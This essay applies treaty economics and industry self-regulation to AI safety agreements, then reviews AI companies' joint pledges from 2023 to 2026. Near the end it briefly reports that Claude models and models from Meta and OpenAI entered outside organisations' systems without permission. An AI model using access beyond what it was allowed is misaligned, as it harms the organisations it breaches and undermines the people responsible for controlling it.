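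No single country could block the treaty at first. The United States had the largest share, about 36%, which left 64% for everyone else. But when President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, Russia's 17% became indispensable, because the other remaining countries had only about 47%. The European Union wanted the treaty to survive, and in 2004 it agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified later that year, and the treaty took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

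Russia gave up little in return. The clause had made its signature essential, but Russia didn't have to cut emissions because its limit was its 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen far below that when its economy shrank in the 1990s.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, published before the treaty took effect, Barrett (2000) criticized its negotiators for focusing on targets and timetables and giving little thought to participation and enforcement. He warned that the treaty might never take effect, or might not last if it did. It took effect, but his second worry was more accurate. Canada, whose emissions were well above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new limits for the period after 2012. A country that missed its limit was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could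 avoid this by refusing a limit for that period.

The industrialized countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto Protocol limits through 2012 met them, although some had to buy emission credits from elsewhere. This could mean that governments take legal obligations seriously, or that they agree only to what they would have done anyway. Barrett argues that people who debate this often confuse compliance with participation. The worst thing a member can do to the others is to act as though it had never joined, so a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can also deter smaller violations. If a treaty can't deter them from leaving, a country that finds its obligations too expensive can withdraw legally, as Canada did.

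### Why Paris took effect so quickly

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, had a similar clause. It could take effect only after 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had joined. China and the United States, with about 38% between them, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect that November.

This speed is not evidence that the clause made countries do more, because joining commits a government to little. Each country sets its own emissions target under the agreement and faces no penalty for missing it. State of the Planet's *Don’t Be Bewitched by Paris Climate Change Deal* reported Barrett's 2016 argument that governments were able to negotiate the agreement because its targets were voluntary and it had no means of enforcement.

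The clause also did nothing to keep members in. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement stayed in force after both withdrawals, as Barrett's model would predict, because the other members had no reason to end it.

A treaty can therefore pass its threshold while requiring very little of its members. Barrett points out that countries may still free ride under a treaty they all join and obey, because they may have agreed to do too little. A treaty with few members and demanding obligations could achieve more, but he thinks a broad, shallow one may be better when wide participation lowers the total cost.

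The evidence that demanding treaties put countries off is mixed. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* examined more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950. Treaties with more specific obligations had slightly fewer ratifications, but the difference was not statistically significant. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect either. However, a specific obligation can be easy to meet, and negotiators may leave out any term they expect important countries to reject, so the treaties that would have driven countries away may never have been written.

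### Europe's offer to do more

The European Union also made a conditional pledge. It promised to cut its emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020 whatever other countries did. It would raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. European leaders first made the offer in 2007 and took it to the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009.

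European governments never moved to the 30% emissions cut they had offered to make if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The United States proposed cutting its emissions to about 17% below their 2005 level, or only about 4% below their 1990 level, and Congress did not pass the law needed to carry this out. The European condition was also too vague to settle whether it had been met. It did not define "comparable" or "adequately", so European governments, which disagreed about whether 30% was affordable, had to judge for themselves whether others had done enough. AI developers' promises to match their rivals have the same weakness.

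Even a precise condition might not have persuaded anyone. The extra cut amounted to only about 1% of the world's emissions, which was little to offer a country that would have had to transform its energy system in return. Europe's emissions were also about a quarter below their 1990 level by 2019, before the pandemic reduced them further. A government that had expected Europe to make much of the extra cut anyway would have had little reason to change its own policies to secure it.

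Europe might have done better to offer smaller steps, such as cutting one more percentage point each time other countries cut a further stated amount, instead of waiting for several governments to act.

### Two proposed AI treaties

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a paper published by the Existential Risk Observatory. Countries would agree on a computing-power threshold above which AI development would require strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

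The condition in the treaty's name therefore concerns danger, not participation, which makes it an if-then commitment between states. The Observatory says the treaty would need to include the United States and China to be effective, but that is different from a clause that suspends everyone's obligations until both have ratified. Without such a clause, the first countries to join could be bound while the two leading countries were still racing.

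Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

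The plan starts with two particular countries rather than a minimum number of members. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council, and other countries would join over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for another developer to catch up.

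Barrett's reasoning helps explain why starting with just the United States and China might work. If either country left, the other would gain so little by pausing alone that its threat to resume development would be credible even without a minimum-participation clause.

The same threat would not keep smaller countries in the treaty. If a country with no advanced AI industry left, the United States and China would still prefer to continue their pause, so a clause requiring 50 or 100 members would not deter that country from leaving. Scher and colleagues would rely on other incentives, including access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, economic sanctions.

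A greater difficulty is how much the proposal demands. The Paris Agreement attracted the two largest emitters within a year by letting them choose their own targets. This treaty would bar the same two countries from training new models on the scale of some that already existed in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, and they describe stages through which governments could work up to the treaty.

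### What should an AI agreement count?

The number of countries that ratify an AI treaty would be a poor measure of whether it could work, because fifty-five countries could ratify it without any of them being home to a frontier developer. Kyoto's negotiators avoided a similar problem by counting emissions as well as countries, and an AI treaty could count computing power.

The percentage would determine which companies had a veto. Suppose the five invented companies hold these shares of the industry's computing power: Alder 35%, Birch 30%, Cedar 20%, Dogwood 10% and Elm 5%.

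| Share of computing power required | Companies that could each block the agreement alone |
|---|---|
| 55% | None |
| 75% | Alder and Birch |
| 85% | Alder, Birch and Cedar |
| 100% | All five |

With a threshold of 55%, the agreement could take effect without Alder, the leader. If Alder refused, Birch and Cedar would each gain a veto, as Russia did when the United States rejected Kyoto. A threshold of 75% requires both leaders but could still be met if any one of the other three stayed out.

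Negotiators would have to decide whose computing power to count. A data center might stand in one country, belong to a company from another and train models for a customer in a third. The shares would also go out of date faster than Kyoto's, which could use emissions from 1990 because countries' emissions change fairly slowly. If the world's computing power doubled every year, a figure from two years earlier would cover only a quarter of the current total, and a new developer might not appear in it at all. An AI agreement would need to recalculate the shares regularly.

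Companies are the natural members of an agreement among developers, and there are few enough that it could name those that must join. It could also add a rule for newcomers, such as any company whose training runs pass a stated size. A treaty between states could use the same list and require ratification by every country where a named company trains its models. Each required member could block the agreement by staying out, so the list should include only companies whose absence would make the others want to stop complying.

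If the agreement came up for regular renewal, it could apply the same threshold each time and lapse if the complying firms no longer held 75% of the computing power. This would deter a company from leaving only if the others would be worse off continuing without it. Otherwise they would probably agree to carry on without it.

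## What gives holdouts a reason to join?

A company that would rather stay outside an agreement may still join if outsiders lose something that members keep. Suppose the five invented companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where slowing down lowers a company's own payoff by 5, whatever its rivals do, and raises every other company's payoff by 4. If all five slow down, each gets 4 × 4 − 5, or 11, but any one of them would get 16 by racing while the others slow down.

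Now suppose that the members refuse to do business with outsiders, which costs an outsider 2 for each member.

| Other companies that comply | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from complying, outsiders free to trade | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Gain from complying, members exclude outsiders | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The second row shows the assurance game that the five equal companies played earlier, so three firmly bound members are enough to bring in the other two.

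A reward can work too. If a government paid each member 6, joining would be better whatever the others did, and the agreement would not need a critical mass. But the government would have to pay all five companies a total of 30 for as long as the agreement lasted, whereas excluding outsiders costs nothing once all five have joined.

The threat to exclude outsiders also becomes more believable as the agreement grows. Suppose cutting off an outsider costs each member 1 in lost business. With two members and three outsiders, each member gives up 3 to impose a loss of 4 on each outsider. With four members, each gives up 1 to impose a loss of 8 on the last outsider. These costs make the agreement harder to start, because a company with three complying rivals now only breaks even by joining. However, members may be glad to exclude a company that would otherwise take their customers, whereas dissolving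 the whole agreement would hurt every member.

Outsiders can also retaliate. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that when outsiders retaliate, linking trade to a public good produces an assurance game at best, and may leave the prisoner's dilemma in place. In the paper's experiment, some groups linked the two as soon as one player voted for it, while others needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. The groups that needed a majority tried the link less often, but they coordinated better when they did and had better results overall.

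### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and its members later agreed to phase them out.

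The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. It met this threshold in time to start on January 1, 1989. Barrett and Dannenberg explain the threshold as a way to get past the tipping point. With two-thirds of the market inside the treaty, a producer outside could expect to sell to only the remaining third, which would shrink as more countries joined.

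The restrictions on trade were in *Article 4* of the treaty, whose original text the UN Environment Programme publishes. They came in stages:

- Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members.
- Within three years, they had to draw up a list of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those too.
- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs.

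Members never adopted the last restriction because experts found it impracticable. The article also let members trade with a country that had not joined if that country obeyed the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it, so a government could avoid the ban without signing the treaty.

Poorer countries got more time to comply, and from 1990 they also got money. Rich countries agreed to pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). India at first resisted joining because it planned to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

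The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* reports that 46 countries joined initially, including the main producers. By 2009 every country had joined.

### Did the trade ban make it tip?

Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade restrictions. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) points out that members never had to use them because the threat was enough. Governments believed the threat because each member worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty (leakage), and a trade ban would prevent this. Barrett also thinks the threat was legitimate because every party had a say in it and poorer countries received compensation.

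Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States and some other countries would each have gained by cutting CFCs unilaterally, so the Montreal Protocol did not have to solve a prisoner's dilemma. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the treaty's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries complied and $1.4 trillion if none did.

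Substitutes kept the cost of phasing out CFCs low under the Montreal Protocol. Barrett acknowledges that conditions were unusually favorable, partly because the companies that made CFCs were also in the best position to make the replacements. The treaty gave these companies a market for the replacements as it shut down their market for CFCs.

The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different countries. In Granovetter's terms, the United States had a threshold of zero, meaning it would act even if no other country did. Its reasons for acting do not explain why countries that expected to gain much less or planned to build a CFC industry also joined. The shrinking market could have been decisive for them.

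Wagner (2016) looked for this effect in when countries ratified the treaty, using a model in which each new member can make joining more or less attractive to the rest. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the results as evidence that early members caused others to join because of the trade restrictions. But the import ban and the fund both began around 1990, while substitutes were also improving, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from the ban. The safest conclusion is that private benefits got the treaty started, and that trade restrictions and money helped make it universal.

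Substitutes may be the hardest part of the Montreal Protocol for AI developers to copy. Refrigerators work about as well without CFCs, so customers had little reason to buy from countries that still used them. Under an agreement to slow down, members would offer less capable models than they otherwise could, and an outsider could offer customers better ones. A common standard for testing or security would be closer to the Montreal Protocol, particularly if the developers with the best safeguards could sell them to the others.

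### Two industries that policed themselves

Companies in other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with and without penalties. The US chemical industry started its Responsible Care program in 1989, when the industry had a poor reputation, especially after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the industry rose from 40% to 58%. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones.

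The industry's trade association required all its members to adopt the program, which had more than 100 recommended practices. Members set their own targets for pollution, graded their own progress and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the results, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

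King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. The program grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and part of the industry.

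Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the program started and improved more slowly afterwards. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but King and Lenox found no evidence that membership helped companies improve.

The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test could use data only from the few companies that changed status after 1990. Members might also have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier.

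Still, the pattern fits what economists would predict. A polluter gains more than a clean company from a badge that makes them look alike, so a program without penalties attracts companies that want to hide poor records. An AI safety pledge that anyone can sign and nobody checks could attract the least careful developers for the same reason.

US nuclear power companies went much further after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors visit and grade every plant. Chief executives see one another's grades at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. An insurer the utilities jointly own requires them to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires each reactor's owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other reactor, so every company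 has a financial reason to care how safely the others run theirs.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can close a plant. By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission. In one case, the commission inspected the plant and shut it down.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks members? | Members check themselves | INPO's inspectors |
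| Who sees the results? | The trade association | Other chief executives and the insurer |
| What can happen to a laggard? | Gentle pressure and offers of help | Embarrassment, higher premiums and, through the regulator, closure |

INPO's president, James Ellis, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s. By 2010, the usual number was zero. It is hard to tell how much of this drop INPO caused, because every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody could compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and because the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

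King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely and judged it highly successful. He attributed this partly to the small number of companies and partly to regulation that reduced competition between them. A utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. Frontier AI developers are even fewer than nuclear utilities, but they compete with each other for the same customers.

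### Signing Europe's code

The European Union has a voluntary code for AI developers that is backed by a regulator. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of serious harm, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing the code is optional, but companies must obey the law whether or not they sign.

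Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the code. Elon Musk's company, then called xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

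A company that signs the code gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and warned that other companies might receive more requests for information. It can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. These rewards are modest, but they didn't need to be large, because a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act.

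The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. After four months, it is too early to know how readily the Commission will use these powers.

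Losing the European market could cost a developer much more than the fine. If Elm had annual revenue of €50 billion and earned a fifth of it in Europe, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion, while leaving Europe would cost it €10 billion a year in revenue. A developer that expected to earn more than €1.5 billion from breaking the rules might accept the fine, but would be more reluctant to lose its European customers.

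The code's main limitation is that it makes developers manage the risks of their models without restricting how fast they build new ones. The Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so it has much less effect on a model that an American developer uses only in its own laboratories.

### Insurers, government buyers and release controls

Insurance helped INPO, and it might give AI developers a reason to be careful even without a regulator. It could change their incentives because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $200 million. It would not take a precaution that cost $300 million a year and halved the risk, because that would reduce its expected loss by only $100 million.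 If the law made it insure the full amount, the same precaution could cut its premium by about $500 million a year.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. Otherwise insurance can make matters worse, since the company pays for less of the damage it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that the market alone is unlikely to produce the right kind of cover. It proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it owned alone, since it would just be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but he reports that it did not fund the study.

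A mutual insurer would give each developer a reason to monitor the others, as the nuclear insurer does for its members. A legal requirement to carry insurance would apply even to developers that refused to sign an agreement, though a holdout with no assets or business in the country that passed the law could avoid it. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that worries many AI researchers. It could at most charge premiums for the risk of smaller accidents with the same causes.

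Governments can also favor careful developers when they buy AI, though a government may have priorities other than caution. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer that expects to lose contracts for keeping a restriction has a reason to drop it.

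The US government's influence over releases is more direct. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

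The US government has therefore shown that it can keep a model off the market, much as the nuclear regulator can close a plant. That power could support an agreement if each developer knew that its rivals faced the same treatment. So far developers have little evidence that they do, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. If Alder cannot tell what the government would require of Birch, the government's power gives Alder no more confidence that Birch will be careful. Control over releases also does little about models that companies train and use in secret.

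### The holdouts that are hardest to reach

All these measures depend on something a government or a group of companies can withhold, such as customers, contracts or permission to release a model. They work best on a company like Meta, which has offices, assets and users in the countries concerned. They work much less well on a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, and the developer may have no office or paying customers in the West to lose.

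American companies already use these models widely. According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported on November 20 that startups and large companies were adopting them because they were cheap, easy to customize and effective. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the adoption a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

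Their recommendations resemble parts of the Montreal Protocol. The ban would limit the market for outsiders' products, and the American models would serve as the substitute. A government could enforce the ban by fining a company in San Francisco for using a model from Hangzhou, even if it cannot fine the model's developer.

Montreal's negotiators also found that such a ban could stop imports of refrigerators containing CFCs, but not of products merely made with them. Similarly, an inspector could check whether a travel company was running a Chinese model to answer its customers, but it would be much harder to tell whether a programmer had used one to write the company's software. A model is also a file, so customs officers could not keep it out of the country as they can a shipment of chemicals.

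A ban might also do little to change the developers' behavior. A company that gives its weights away may earn nothing from many of its American users, so it would lose little if they stopped using them. Supporters of a ban might answer that wide use brings a developer influence, talent and investment. But the House chairs' proposal aims to protect American users and offers a Chinese developer no way back into the market if it becomes more careful.

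The Montreal Protocol let countries that obeyed its rules without joining avoid its trade restrictions, and it paid poorer countries to comply. An AI agreement could similarly admit any model that passed its tests, wherever the developer was based. Members could give outsiders free use of their safety tools and pay for the testing. Chinese developers might still refuse, especially if their government saw the tests as an American attempt to inspect their work. But they would at least have something to gain by being careful, and the threat to exclude them would look more legitimate.

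### How far behind must a holdout be?

If a holdout will not join on any terms, the others have to decide whether they can go ahead without it. That depends on how far behind it is and how quickly it would catch up. Suppose the members are ahead by G months of full-speed work. If they slow to a speed of g while the holdout works at a speed of s, where 1 is full speed, their lead lasts G/(s − g) months.

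The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that American developers are about six months ahead of the nearest Chinese company.

| | Holdout works at full speed | Holdout works at 80% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Members stop completely | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| Members slow to half speed | 12 months | 20 months |

The second column might apply if the holdout was short of advanced chips, or if it had been learning from the members' newest models and now had fewer to copy. A holdout could also speed up if the slowdown brought it new customers.

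Members would probably be unwilling to lose their whole lead. If they insisted on staying at least two months ahead of a holdout working at full speed, they could work at half speed for only eight months. To keep that margin while working at half speed for a year, they would need to start eight months ahead.

The members would start to lose customers before the holdout caught up. American companies already choose Chinese models that are some months behind the best, which shows that many customers will give up some capability for a lower price. The leading developers lose this business even when they race, so the customers they would lose by slowing down are the additional ones who would leave as the gap narrowed. They could estimate that number from what happened when Chinese developers narrowed the gap in the past.

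The danger from the holdout depends on how the members use the year. If safety researchers learned how to control more capable models and published what they learned, the holdout could reach the members' level with better safeguards than it would have had otherwise. If the members learned little or kept it to themselves, they would have given up most of their lead without making the holdout any safer.

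Members could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance on the smallest lead over holdouts they would accept and on the tests that would measure it. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a "significant lead" doesn't specify how large that lead must be. With a stated number, each member could estimate how long the others would keep to the agreement. The tests would cover only released models, so members would need to allow for the possibility that a holdout might have a better unreleased one.

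## Have AI companies kept the safety pledges they signed together?

A developer deciding whether to trust its rivals can look at whether they kept earlier promises. AI companies have signed three large joint safety pledges: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" in the accord's title refers broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

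| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, protect their weights and report their limits | Publish a safety framework and withhold models that are too risky | Set up internal controls and have others check them |
| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at first, then December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
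| Who checks compliance | Nobody named | Nobody named | An auditor the company hires, and its own board |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

None of the three makes a company's obligations depend on how many others join.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, followed by eight more companies in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and use AI to tackle large social problems.

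The promises were to last until laws on the same subjects took effect, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). At first they covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this wording let a company behind the leaders release its best model yet without having to test it or report on it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any new model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

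The companies pledged to release a model's weights "only when intended", but GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the announcement gave no details of how they would decide this. Improve the News' *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards* noted at the time that the agreements also did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

The 2025 study scored all 16 signatories on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for conduct a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies that signed in July 2023 generally did better than those that joined later. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

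A company that scored zero may still have had good security and kept quiet about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories also had little to do with frontier models. Scale AI, for example, was best known for preparing other companies' training data. The scores are therefore an uncertain measure of what the companies did, but a better measure of how far the pledge could reassure a rival, because a rival usually sees only what a company discloses.

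### Who wrote the frameworks promised at Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

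The rest of the text gave companies more discretion. They promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that in practice a developer could, for example, disclose where its computing clusters are and how many weeks outside testers will have, details that the commitments do not specify.

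METR, which tests AI models, also tracks the published frameworks. It had found twelve by March 2025 and listed the same twelve that December. They came from 12 of the eventual 20 signatories, including 10 of the original 16. All twelve had appeared by the deadline or within weeks of it, although xAI's was only a draft. xAI promised to finish it within three months, missed that date too, and published a final version in August. METR's list included none of the Chinese signatories.

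Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit began, so the pledge could have prompted at most the other nine to publish theirs.

Frameworks that have appeared since the end of 2025 are even harder to credit to the Seoul pledge. The EU's code requires signatories that make the most capable models to write one, and a California law has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026. A count of frameworks today therefore includes companies that are obeying a law as well as those keeping their pledge.

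The count also doesn't measure what the frameworks contain. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other eleven could have reached 52%. Almost none of the companies had specified the capability level at which they would pause development, although the Seoul commitments included planning for that case.

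SaferAI's criteria were stricter than the commitments, so a low score is not necessarily a breach. But judging by the 52% figure, the companies were not learning much from each other. Each could read its rivals' frameworks for free, yet most left out safeguards that a competitor had already written down.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as policies. In the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, which had all signed at Seoul, got a D. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, got a D and a D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

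In 2023 the institute campaigned for a six-month pause in AI development, so it is not a neutral judge, and eight companies are too few for a statistical test. Still, outside the top three, knowing whether a company had signed was almost no help in predicting its grade. King and Lenox found something similar in the chemical industry, where members of Responsible Care were no cleaner than other companies.

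A company may also revise its framework without breaking the pledge. The signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would explain any changes publicly, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Anthropic explained the change when it dropped its promise to pause. But the change is hard to reconcile with the separate promise not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, and the commitments don't name anyone to decide whether it broke that promise.

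### Was Google late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro?

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. Google released the model to the public on March 25, 2025, without a safety report, and called it an experimental version. On April 16, it published a six-page model card describing the model's abilities and safety tests, but critics complained that the card contained little detail.

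In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set dates for its safety reports, and to name the governments and outside organizations that test each model.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the spring it had said it would publish a model card once the model was generally available. The model did not become generally available until June 17.

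| When does deployment happen? | Date | The model card was |
|---|---|---|
| When the public can first use the model | March 25 | 22 days late |
| When Google declares the model generally available | June 17 | 62 days early |

The text of the pledges is consistent with each of these readings. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks. In 2023 they promised reports on all significant public releases. Neither pledge requires a company to publish the report by the day of the release.

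Google therefore has a reasonable case that it did not break the letter of either pledge, but its critics have the better argument about the pledges' purpose. Millions of people could use the model, and labeling it experimental did not change any danger it posed. The report came three weeks after the release, too late to help anyone decide whether the release was safe.

Like Google, OpenAI relied on its own definition. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that the model was not a frontier model. A company that can decide what counts as "deployed" or "frontier" will rarely have to admit breaking a pledge.

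The letter carried no penalty, but the criticism may have had some effect. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November and published a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities the same month. It might have done so anyway, since the EU's rules for such models had taken effect in August.

### The accord of September 2026

Both earlier pledges provided for outsiders to test models. The 2026 accord is the first of the three to call for an external auditor who assesses whether a company's safety controls work. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft signed both of the earlier pledges but not this one. It calls for four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

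- **Controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover biological, chemical and cyber risks and prevent models from hacking into other systems.
- **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls work.
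- **A committee of independent board members.** It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The passage on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own.

The fourth layer addresses a weakness that became public on the day of the signing. Basu recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, a team raising such warnings would also report to board members who do not work for the chief executive. Those members might not act, since a board also has a duty to investors who may want the model released.

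The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The four layers give them little opportunity for this, because each company's auditors report to its own board. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could give them more chances to learn about each other's work.

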